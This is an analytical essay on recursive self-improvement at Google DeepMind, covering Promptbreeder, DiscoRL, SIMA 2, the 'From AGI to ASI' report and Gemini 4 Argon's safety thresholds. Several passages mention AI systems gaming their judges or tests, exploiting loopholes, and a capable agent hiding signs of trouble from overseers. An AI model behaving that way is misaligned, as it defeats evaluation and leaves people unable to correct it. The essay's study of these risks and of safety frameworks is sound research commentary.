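Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended but narrow. Its successive versions surprised expert players, who could improve by studying them, but only at Go. Foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, have the opposite problem. They know something about almost everything, but a model trained on a fixed dataset will eventually have nothing new for an observer who has learned that dataset. The proposal is to combine the two, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

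1. An ASI can do a wide range of tasks at a level no person can match, so it must keep finding solutions that no person has found.
2. Existing human data is unlikely to teach this. Good text may soon run out, and people rarely record how they arrived at an idea.
3. The system must therefore create its own data, much as scientists do, by making guesses, testing them against evidence and building on the results.
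4. An unguided search would mostly find useless things. Foundation models can guide it, because they have absorbed what people find interesting and can make sensible changes to existing ideas.

AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search is one example of this recipe, with the user's evaluator supplying the evidence.

### Does the argument hold?

The usefulness of the argument depends on how broadly we define "open-ended". *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) contrasts open-ended innovation with systems whose task, vocabulary, objective and verifier people fix in advance. AlphaProof and AlphaGo are both such systems, yet Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo open-ended. In their broad sense, an ASI must be open-ended almost by definition, since anything that keeps outdoing people will keep surprising them. But this gives little guidance on how to build one.

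In the narrower sense, the claim is more interesting but also more doubtful. AlphaProof Nexus settled long-open problems just by producing proofs that Lean verified, so AI can evidently go beyond human knowledge without choosing its own goals. It may still need open-ended search to invent new fields or to decide which questions are worth asking.

Another difficulty is that the definition depends on the observer. An aircraft design that teaches an engineering student something would mean nothing to a mouse and might already be familiar to a superintelligent alien. In Go, an average player may be unable to learn anything from a superhuman program's strange moves, and an oracle that knew perfect play would never find them novel. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once we fix the observer, and they treat people as the observers who matter most.

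But an ASI whose discoveries people couldn't learn from would then be superhuman without meeting the definition. So open-endedness for human observers can't be essential to every ASI. It may well be essential to any ASI we would want, and the paper comes close to saying this in its discussion of safety.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from machines what they would almost never discover themselves. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes a game in which the best strategy is to accept early losses in order to reach larger rewards. In all-human groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. In groups that at first included machine players, people picked up the strategy, and in 9 of 15 groups every later generation had human players who learned it. This is encouraging, but the strategy is easy to copy once seen, and most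 superhuman discoveries may be much harder to follow.

The definition also leaves open what makes novelty useful. Hughes and colleagues count as interesting whatever parts of a product the observer has decided to predict. A program that invented increasingly elaborate imaginary languages, each building on the last, could pass both tests with a linguist as the observer without being useful to anyone. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that a system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) similarly objects that novel and learnable products may still lack value and meaning.

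*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) addresses this gap with a test of whether an agent must keep acquiring useful information to keep improving its performance. Unlimited rewards alone aren't enough to pass, because an agent that earned a point for every number it counted could keep scoring forever without learning anything. This is a better test, but someone still has to choose the rewards.

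### Prompts and learning rules

Google DeepMind has built several systems that take steps along this route. An early one, from Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, tried to improve its own way of searching. The aim was to find a task prompt, P, that helps a language model answer some kind of question. A mutation prompt, M, tells the model how to rewrite P, and a third instruction, H, tells it how to rewrite M:

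P′ = LLM(M + P) and M′ = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign joins two pieces of text. Promptbreeder typically kept 50 candidates and ran for 20 to 30 generations. Each contest tested two candidates on 100 training questions and replaced the loser with a rewritten copy of the winner.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 model to 83.9 per cent, from 60.5 per cent with a prompt designed by people. Another automatic method, OPRO, had reached 80.2 per cent with a prompt that included the words "Take a deep breath". The comparison with OPRO is more relevant to self-improvement because OPRO, unlike Promptbreeder, never changes its instruction for rewriting prompts, although the two methods differ in other ways too. Fernando and colleagues found that removing any of Promptbreeder's self-referential parts almost always made the results worse.

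Promptbreeder's winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". This suggests that the search found a quirk of PaLM 2 more than a general insight into mathematics, and a newer model would probably need a new search. The search improved the prompts and some of the instructions for rewriting them. People set the training questions, the scoring and the order in which the model used the prompts in advance, and the model's weights never changed.

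A learning rule is closer to the core of AI development than a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the rule determines how an agent changes in response to the results of its actions, and people normally write it as a set of equations. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues replaced the equations with a neural network. Many agents, each in its own environment, learned with the same rule. The researchers' program then calculated how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, adjusted the rule and repeated the process. They called the result DiscoRL.

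The first version of DiscoRL learned from 57 Atari games and then worked in two sets of environments it had not been trained on. A second version also trained on those environments, and the researchers tested both versions on three more games, including NetHack. DiscoRL beat the best human-designed rules or was competitive with them, and it improved as the researchers added more varied and complex environments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 forerunner, had trained its rule only on toy environments.

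DiscoRL partly answers Anders Sandberg's objection to AlphaGo Zero, that people had supplied the clever insights behind its design, because an automatic process designed part of DiscoRL's learning method. But people still chose the environments, the rewards and the procedure for adjusting the learning rule. The improvement also doesn't feed back into the process, because an agent that gets better at Atari is no better at designing learning rules. It would feed back only if a discovered rule also improved the training of models that can do AI research.

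### Generated worlds and an agent that practises in them

AdA ran out of novelty partly because it ran out of interesting tasks. Google DeepMind's Genie models might remove that limit. They are world models, which predict what an agent will see after each action. According to *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025), earlier world models covered a limited set of environments, while Genie creates a new one from a text description or a starting image. With Genie 3, a person or an agent can explore the result in real time with a keyboard and mouse. Genie can create practically endless worlds, but someone has to describe each one, and a separate judge has to decide whether the agent has succeeded.

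SIMA 2 is an agent that can practise in such worlds. It is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. It plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and pressing keys, as a person would. Most of its game data came from human players. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance.

The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 learn from its own play in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not seen in training. In the full version of this process, one Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts.

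SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list, with the pass mark set at 50. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them and averaged a higher score than experienced human players. However, the same kind of Gemini judge scored both the training and the final attempts, so some of the gain may have come from learning what the judge scores highly. Progress through the game is a better test. With a person giving the instructions, the agent that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

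The SIMA Team also had the agent practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural ones. It improved on most tasks there, such as finding a red mushroom. This result matters more for open-endedness than the ASKA result because the agent's skill carried over to worlds quite unlike those it had practised in.

This followed a lot of human work. Ordinary Gemini models without the game training succeeded at only 3.2 per cent (Flash-Lite) and 7.0 per cent (Pro) of the team's tasks. People also designed the scoring guide, matched it to human preferences, and told the task-setting model to concentrate on skills needed to progress in the game. Practice improved SIMA 2 but not the task setter or the judge.

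Learning to play also made the model worse at some other tasks. SIMA 2 scored about 15 per cent lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and nearly 20 per cent lower on a science test. The team calls these reductions modest, but they would become serious if they recurred over many rounds of self-improvement.

The SIMA Team suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks forever. That is possible, but the experiments were far too short to show it, and AdA also kept improving until it reached its limits.

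### Learning from the world instead of from people

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, agree in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data won't be enough, but they draw a more radical conclusion. They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years instead of single conversations, until this experience far outweighs the human data used in today's systems.

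Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated another hundred million through its own attempts. They also imagine an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. To do better, it would have had to test its assumptions against the world, as people eventually did.

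Silver and Sutton disagree with Hughes and colleagues mostly about how to judge the results. Hughes and colleagues want foundation models to guide the search because these models have learned human ideas of what is interesting. Silver and Sutton think that human judgement limits what an agent can achieve, because people will reject good ideas they don't yet understand. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it tasted good, while an expert who only reads the recipe has to guess. SIMA 2 falls in between, since its judge evaluates what the agent did but is a model trained largely on human data.

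The two papers also differ on goals. The agent Silver and Sutton describe tries to maximise a reward that reflects what its user wants, and any novelty is a by-product. Hughes and colleagues see continuing novelty as central, although they include reinforcement learning among the ways to achieve it.

Silver and Sutton are probably right that human approval alone is a poor guide to new discoveries. But AlphaProof could check its proofs with Lean, and few real-world goals can be checked as reliably. For example, an AI tutor rewarded for exam results might drill its students on past papers. For new materials, they suggest using measurements from a simulator as the reward, but that kind of reward gave GNoME misleading results.

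Two leading researchers behind this work have since left Google DeepMind. Silver left to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote both the open-endedness paper and *Promptbreeder*, is now a co-founder of the start-up Recursive, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

### The safety problem

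Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness together, and that nobody should try to build an open-ended system without solving the safety problems. An open-ended agent explores aggressively, which is tolerable in a simulator but could be dangerous in the real world. It may exploit loopholes or pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. People may stop understanding what it produces, and governments may not adapt in time. Systems that are safe on their own might also interact badly.

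Such a system is especially hard to steer because it is unpredictable by design and may lack the clear objective that people can change in an ordinary agent. Hughes and colleagues suggest using human feedback and tools that explain a system's behaviour, and building systems whose purpose includes teaching their observers. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

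Learnability helps with oversight, but perhaps less than it seems to. The paper quotes the researcher Lisa Soros, who says that an open-ended system should surprise us "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Understanding afterwards is good enough for a theorem, but it may come too late when an agent can run code on other people's computers or order chemicals. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* adds that exploration creates new possibilities without making anyone responsible for choosing among them.

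Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which no longer think in human terms may be harder to interpret. But they also say that an agent that learns from experience could notice that people are unhappy and change its behaviour, and that its designers could correct a bad reward gradually. Such corrections would work for mistakes that people notice early and can undo, but would be much less useful against a capable agent that had learned to hide signs of trouble, or against a single mistake with permanent effects.

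They also expect the slowness of physical experiments to naturally limit the pace of self-improvement, but this would not have slowed Promptbreeder, DiscoRL or SIMA 2, which learned entirely on computers.

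## Google DeepMind's 2026 report on the path from AGI to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a 57-page report from June 2026, Genewein and colleagues suppose that people will build human-level AI and consider what might happen next. They discuss several things that could slow self-improvement, including the time experiments take. The report's 14 authors include Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate.

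The report is a research paper that mostly sets out possibilities and open questions. It is not a company policy or an official forecast, and it makes no promises about what Google will build. Genewein and colleagues all wrote it as members of Google DeepMind, which lists it among its publications with its own website as the venue. The laboratory had planned work on this topic since at least 2025, when a job advertisement quoted in 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a Post AGI Research Scientist* listed "AGI to ASI" as a research area. The team assumes that researchers will solve AI safety well enough for progress to continue, but warns that this is "by no means a given".

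### How high the bars are

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean a system about as intelligent as one person, performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a fairly low bar, because the median person is not an expert at most things. The first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks, as current models are.

The bar for ASI is far higher than for AGI, because an ASI must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. This rules out specialists like AlphaFold and AlphaGo. As an illustration, the team says an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. With 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work. The 2010 cut-off stops the experts from building an ASI to solve the problem for them. The report's summary describes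 the comparison more loosely, as thousands of experts working for years. A system that merely matched a human expert in every field would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

Universal AI is the theoretical maximum. Legg and Hutter had earlier proposed scoring an agent, π, by its average performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all tasks μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect on a task. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, favours the simpler ones, and plans accordingly.

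No computer can run AIXI exactly, or even calculate the score. The theory gives a precise meaning to the idea that intelligence continues well beyond the human level, but it doesn't help much to predict how fast anyone will get there. The team compares it to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell an engineer how to build a modern engine.

### Scale, new methods and groups

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once and reinforce each other. One is to keep scaling up. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Scaling is the only route with a long historical record to extrapolate, but that record mainly covers inputs, and nobody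 knows how much new ability each further tenfold increase will produce.

A second route is a change of paradigm, such as models that keep learning after training without forgetting what they knew. Paradigm changes are almost impossible to forecast. A third route is to organise many AGI systems into something like a company or a market, which could be more capable than any of its members. The fourth is recursive self-improvement.

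### What would make the loop speed up or fade

The team compares three kinds of recursive self-improvement to the ways in which people became more capable:

- Genetic: AI improves the code of AI systems or the design of their chips. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for training Gemini is an example.
- Memetic, or cultural: AI produces something reusable, such as a tool, a proof or better training data, which saves later systems some of the work. AlphaProof improved in this way by training on its own proofs.
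- Cooperative: AI agents specialise, do the same work with fewer resources, and use the savings to support more agents and further specialisation.

Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this sort are arguably already running, with people involved. They are least sure about the cooperative kind, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and a general model can become a specialist with just a different prompt.

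For the loop to speed up, each round of improvement must be bigger than the last, so g in the toy sum near the start must stay above 1. The result could be hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real system can do this, and the team expects some limit to slow growth, producing an S-shaped curve. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who regards sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. Nobody knows at what point growth in AI research would start to slow.

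The loop could fade because even fully automated researchers would have to wait for training runs, experiments and new chip factories. Returns may also diminish. The performance of AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, eventually levelled off, and models that train repeatedly on their own output can get worse.

In a later revision, the team added what it calls the Evaluation Problem, which is that a self-improving system may soon reach the maximum score on its tests or exploit flaws in them. This is probably the most convincing obstacle to self-improvement, because it has already happened on a small scale with AlphaEvolve and the scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested. People would also struggle to write hard enough tests for a superhuman system.

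### A hundred million copies

Perhaps the most striking argument in the report doesn't require AI to get any smarter. Suppose that individual systems stop improving at the level of AGI, and that at first there is only enough computing power to run 1,000 of them. If effective compute continues to grow tenfold a year, the number after five years is

1,000 × 10⁵ = 100,000,000

Alternatively, the same computing power could run one million copies at 100 times the speed. Genewein and colleagues ask whether this would amount to ASI and, if not, whether another five or ten years of growth would.

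The total depends heavily on the growth rate. The tenfold figure includes a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which might not continue if AI models have stopped improving. The threefold figure also comes mainly from reductions in the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, while the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run one. Without the gain from algorithms, growth is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year, and five years gives about 740,000 copies. If spending on hardware also stopped growing, there would be only about 7,600. The team also cites a rough estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, which would give nearly 10 billion.

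A more basic problem is that these are copies of a system with median human ability. A hundred million ordinary people wouldn't necessarily solve a problem that had defeated 20,000 specialists. Copying has one big advantage, though: a single copy could study a subject for years and then be duplicated with everything it had learned, which is impossible with a human expert. This only works if the system can keep learning for that long, which current models do badly.

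### When the work doesn't divide

Many projects also contain steps that have to happen in order. If these make up a fraction s of the work, and N workers can share the rest perfectly, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. If a job would take one copy ten years and 5 per cent of it is strictly sequential, a hundred million copies would need six months, and 1,000 copies would need only a few days longer. A million copies running 100 times faster would finish in about two days, because speed also shortens the sequential steps. The faster copies are therefore much more useful for this sort of work, although making one chain of reasoning run 100 times faster may be harder than starting more chains. The report lists the time chips spend moving data as a possible bottleneck.

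Coordination is the next difficulty. If every copy reported to a manager in charge of ten, an organisation of 100 million would need about eight layers. Copies could exchange information much faster than people do, but they may also share the same blind spots. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 101 copies is right about 98 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Human groups benefit from having varied members, and Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how far a group of near-identical models could do the same. They also warn that false beliefs could spread through such a group.

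OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is some evidence that large teams of agents can be useful. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is roughly 100 years of running time if all of them ran throughout. The evidence is limited because a computer could check the proof, and because we don't know how well 1,000 agents would have done.

Experiments limit how much extra copies of a researcher can speed up a project. If three years of a ten-year project go on experiments that nobody can shorten or run side by side, the project will take at least three years. AI research has a further problem, because a chip running a copy can't train an experimental model at the same time.

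Human experts face all of these limits too. To qualify as ASI, the copies only have to beat a large human organisation, which also has to coordinate its work and wait for experiments. They could probably do this on work that is easy to divide and check, but the claim that they could do it on virtually all tasks is much stronger. The team expects large enough groups to be superhuman "at least in a quantitative sense", which seems about right, and asks for experiments to measure how a group's ability grows with its size.

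### Hard limits and delays

Genewein and colleagues treat some limits as absolute. Information can't travel faster than light, computation needs energy, and building things takes time. Some physical processes can't be sped up and are too complex to simulate accurately. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Some mathematical questions are impossible for any computer to answer, and others would take too long.

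These limits apply to every possible ASI, but they rule out little. For example, no computer will ever search through every possible game of chess, yet ordinary programs already play far better than any person. The team therefore can't use these limits to determine whether an ASI could cure ageing.

It calls the other obstacles "frictions", and regards the severity of each as an open question:

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | The team's assessment |
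|---|---|---|
| Training data | Good human text may run out later this decade | A delay, if simulations and AI-generated data can fill the gap |
| Money, energy and hardware | Each step up in scale costs more | Possibly a major bottleneck if progress depends on scale alone, but minor if better algorithms drive it |
| The current type of model | Problems such as hallucination may persist | Perhaps only a delay, but some flaws could be fundamental |
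| Harder research | New ideas take more and more effort to find | Perhaps only a minor delay |
| Abstraction barrier | Models trained on human ideas may be unable to form truly new concepts | Could hold each system at the level of AGI, though groups might still go further |
| Evaluation Problem | Tests stop measuring real improvement | Unsolved, and one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement |

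The report looks too optimistic about sustaining progress as research gets harder. The team cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months at the same cost. But part of the tenfold growth comes from research on algorithms, so the comparison assumes some of the progress it is supposed to explain. It also leaves out the experiments that Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the extra researchers would still need to run.

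The abstraction barrier, proposed by co-author Alexander Lerchner, is the most speculative entry. The report describes a hypothetical modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. The team thinks it highly improbable that such a model could arrive at general relativity. That may be right, but nobody has run the experiment. The recent proofs of famous conjectures don't settle the matter either, because the AI systems could draw on concepts that mathematicians had already developed.

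Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, though they say their confidence is low. They find it more likely that progress will either level off before AGI or continue fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI. They also can't rule out a sudden jump through self-improvement. They write that reaching ASI "within the next decade or two cannot easily be dismissed".

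### Reception and tone

Early coverage was largely favourable. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that champions economic growth and technology, highlighted the team's admission that the future is unpredictable. 新智元's Chinese article *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) was much less cautious. Its headline states as fact that 100 million human-level AIs are ASI, which the team had posed as a question.

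The report is also more guarded than Google's product promotion. In the AlphaEvolve update a month earlier, Novikov and colleagues predicted that self-optimising algorithms would drive the next breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues also cite AlphaEvolve as a concrete form of self-improvement, but add that self-improvement loops like this may fizzle out fairly quickly.

Some of the difference comes from the occasion, since Legg has signed texts in both styles. The introduction to the DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's new essay forum, begins "As we near AGI", and Legg signed it with Hassabis and James Manyika. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, summed up the message as "AGI is close". In the report Legg co-wrote three months earlier, AGI may arrive "perhaps within the next decade or less", or progress may stall first.

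By November, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) described the period beyond AGI as a subject for "empirical research and governance questions" instead of philosophical speculation. Most of that research on self-improvement has yet to happen. The report calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use early measurements of a self-improvement loop to predict when it will level off. To fit these laws, researchers would first need to know how much AI is speeding up AI research now.

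## Google DeepMind's own measurements of AI-driven research

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI was writing most of its production code but that its progress in AI had not significantly sped up. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini development, credited self-improvement with a large part of the laboratory's recent success.

The October result comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the first of the Gemini 4 models. About five of its 217 pages, in a chapter on loss of control, assess the risks of AI-driven AI research. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development), but also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

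"End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a better model. The qualification is important because a laboratory could write code much faster, or tune its kernels in days, without getting to the next model any sooner.

### A steady trend and a model above it

Google's evidence on overall progress is an internal index of its models' capabilities. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the index had been rising at a steady rate.

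A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number for each model. One common way to build one is to give every model an ability, a, and every test question a difficulty, d, and to assume that the model answers correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A statistical program then finds the values of a and d that best fit all the results. Models that took different tests can share a scale if the tests overlap enough. Google's index may work differently, but the purpose of any such index here is to check whether AI is speeding up AI research. If it is, the line of scores against time should bend upwards.

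Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment, so it did not count the score as a sign that AI was accelerating research. This is a reasonable reading, but it takes more than one model to distinguish a one-off jump from faster progress. If models had gained 10 points a year for several years and a new one scored 4 points above the trend, later models might keep gaining 10 points a year from that higher level, or they might gain more each year.

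Outside testers also measured a big jump, though its size depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 on the firm's own index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was more than seven months older. Google had released smaller models in between, and Argon scored only 12 points above one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

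Argon's score also only matched that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google had fallen behind, and a laboratory that is catching up can probably improve faster for a while than the leader, because others have already shown what is possible.

### What the code figures measure

According to The News International's account of Google's report, AI produces over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with a high level of AI involvement (around 75 per cent) rose from about 44 per cent in April 2026 to 91 per cent in September. Around 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or a human contribution.

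These last two figures are compatible. If they describe the same set of changes, at least 79 per cent of changes involved both heavy use of AI and repeated human help, since 91 + 88 − 100 = 79. At most 12 per cent went through without such help. In a typical change at Google DeepMind, therefore, AI does most of the writing and a person repeatedly corrects it.

The 88 per cent figure covers a wide range of human effort, though. Repeated guidance includes both telling an agent twice to tidy up its code and spotting that its whole approach is wrong. The agent might save an engineer nearly a day in the first case and nothing in the second. Tracking the hours that people spend on each change would give Google a much better idea of how close AI is to working alone.

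### Why more AI-written code needn't mean faster progress

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25 per cent of new code across Google as a whole in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026, with human developers reviewing it. If code were the main constraint on AI research, we would expect this threefold rise to show up in the index.

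An example shows how it might not. Suppose a project to improve a model takes 100 days without AI, with 20 spent writing code and 80 spent choosing an idea, waiting for experiments to run, interpreting the results and getting the change approved. Suppose also that AI writes code in a fifth of the time. If AI writes a share p of the code, the coding takes 20 × (1 − 0.8p) days.

| Share of code written by AI | Days of coding | Days of other work | Total |
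|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 25% | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| 50% | 12 | 80 | 92 |
| 75% | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| All | 4 | 80 | 84 |

When AI's share of the code rises from 25 to 75 per cent, the project gets eight days shorter, so the team can do about 9 per cent more projects a year. If the index rose in proportion, a normal gain of 10 points a year would become 10.9. That difference would be easy to miss, since test scores are noisy and models come out at irregular intervals.

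The result depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes 20 of the 100 days. If it took 60, the same rise in AI's share would cut the project from 88 days to 64 and let the team do 38 per cent more projects, an increase that would be much harder to miss. So the steady index is some evidence that writing code was never the main bottleneck, or that AI saves much less time on it than the example assumes.

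Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. If people need eight more days to review the extra code, the gain in the example disappears. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes a similar bottleneck in science generally. According to the paper, agents have already transformed coding and may do the same for research, but the most urgent question is how to validate all the ideas they will produce.

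In AI research, validation usually means running an experiment on scarce chips. A team that could prepare six experiments a week but has chips for only two will still run two, so having AI write the code for the other four won't help. To speed up the research, AI has to help the team choose the best two or reduce the chip time each one needs.

The company-wide share is also a poor measure of AI research because it includes the code for products like Search and Maps. It doesn't measure how valuable the code is, or whether anyone would have written it without AI's help. AI does make some coding jobs much faster. The Decoder reports that engineers and AI agents completed one complex migration, moving code from one system to another, in a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. But unlike most research, a migration is mostly coding, and people know in advance what the result should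 do.

### Google's thresholds for AI research

The Argon report's assessment of research is part of a wider safety process. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out what the company will do when its models become capable enough to pose severe risks. The first version appeared in May 2024, and version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the fourth listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. The framework includes two capability thresholds for machine-learning research, which Google calls critical capability levels.

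A model reaches the acceleration threshold once people have used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation threshold if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable total cost.

These thresholds measure different things. A laboratory could pass the acceleration threshold with every researcher still in place if their output rose enough. The automation threshold is very high and close to what a closed loop would require. A model that could replace most but not all of the teams at a reasonable cost would seem to fall short of it.

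The Argon report's finding of no significant acceleration means, in effect, that Google's models had not passed the first of these thresholds. Its finding that 88 per cent of code changes still needed people is good evidence that the models were well short of the second.

For most risks, Google relies heavily on what it calls early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a threshold. It tries to make these tests conservative, because someone planning an attack might work harder to get dangerous help from a model than Google's testers do. For AI research, Google reasons that no other group is likely to try much harder than it does, so it accepts its own rate of progress as evidence, alongside tests of research skill. Machine-learning research was already one of the four main risk areas in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

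Measuring real progress has a big advantage over using a test. A model can do well on short, tidy research tasks without being much use in a laboratory, and no test captures everything that researchers do. But measuring real progress also has some weaknesses.

Google can recognise that it has passed the acceleration threshold only after progress has sped up, and the index can register the speed-up only once there are better models to test. AI took over a great deal of the coding between April and September 2026, and some of the work on Argon must have happened before that change was complete. If heavy use of AI agents speeds up research, the effect might not be visible until models come out in 2027. The October finding is therefore better evidence about the AI tools of early 2026 than about those of the autumn.

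Google also doesn't put a number on "substantially", and "historical rates" could mean the rate over the past year or the rate before AI began to help. If progress sped up by 15 per cent every year, it would be twice as fast after five years, but a comparison with the previous year would only ever show a 15 per cent increase. A fixed baseline, such as the average rate from 2020 to 2023, would avoid this problem.

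The index would also rise if a rival's AI were speeding up the laboratory's work, but that rise would be little evidence of how dangerous Gemini was. The Decoder notes a report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code.

If a model passed a threshold, Google would have to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. The framework does not require a safety case for further development, so passing a threshold would not by itself stop Google from working on the next model.

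Google also recommends stronger security against theft of the model's weights. On a scale from RAND, an American research institute, it recommends level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for automation. The level for acceleration is lower because Google expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. For automation, Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful AI, which could be catastrophic. It adds that level 4 would have to apply across the whole industry, and accepts that this level might substantially slow innovation.

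### What Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times

The *Financial Times* interview with Kavukcuoglu came out on 29 November 2026. Al Bayan, a Dubai newspaper, published it in Arabic as *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, or "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves" (Morris, 2026). In the interview, Kavukcuoglu attributes the recent leap in the laboratory's abilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, and promises that Google will keep human oversight.

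Google had launched four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between 13 October and 18 November. Gemini was back at the top of the industry's rankings, three months after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. Neon was setting daily records for use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, although Kavukcuoglu would not give user numbers.

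All of this is evidence that Google was doing well, but very little of it helps explain why. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the interview contains no figure for how much self-improvement helped. The interview also never directly quotes Kavukcuoglu using the words "recursive self-improvement", which are the newspaper's summary. Faisal describes AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. For a measured benefit, he relies on a result from 2025, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time.

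Kavukcuoglu gave other reasons in the same interview. He told Morris that nothing had changed overnight. Six or seven months earlier, the laboratory had worked out which investments it needed and committed to them, and these had gradually started to produce results. He also pointed to Alphabet's ten-year strategy of building its own chips, data centres, models and products. These reasons closely resemble the explanation in the safety report, where Google credited Argon's score to computing power and organisational investment.

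He had been more specific on a Google DeepMind podcast earlier in November. According to Faisal, he said AI agents controlled only a slice of the computing power used to train the next generation of Gemini, with people still deciding the direction. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) refers instead to part of the computing power used to develop it. Development is broader, because it includes many small experiments as well as the main training run. Letting agents choose and launch their own small experiments would be a real step towards a closed loop, but letting them manage the main run would be a much bigger one.

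### Can both accounts be right?

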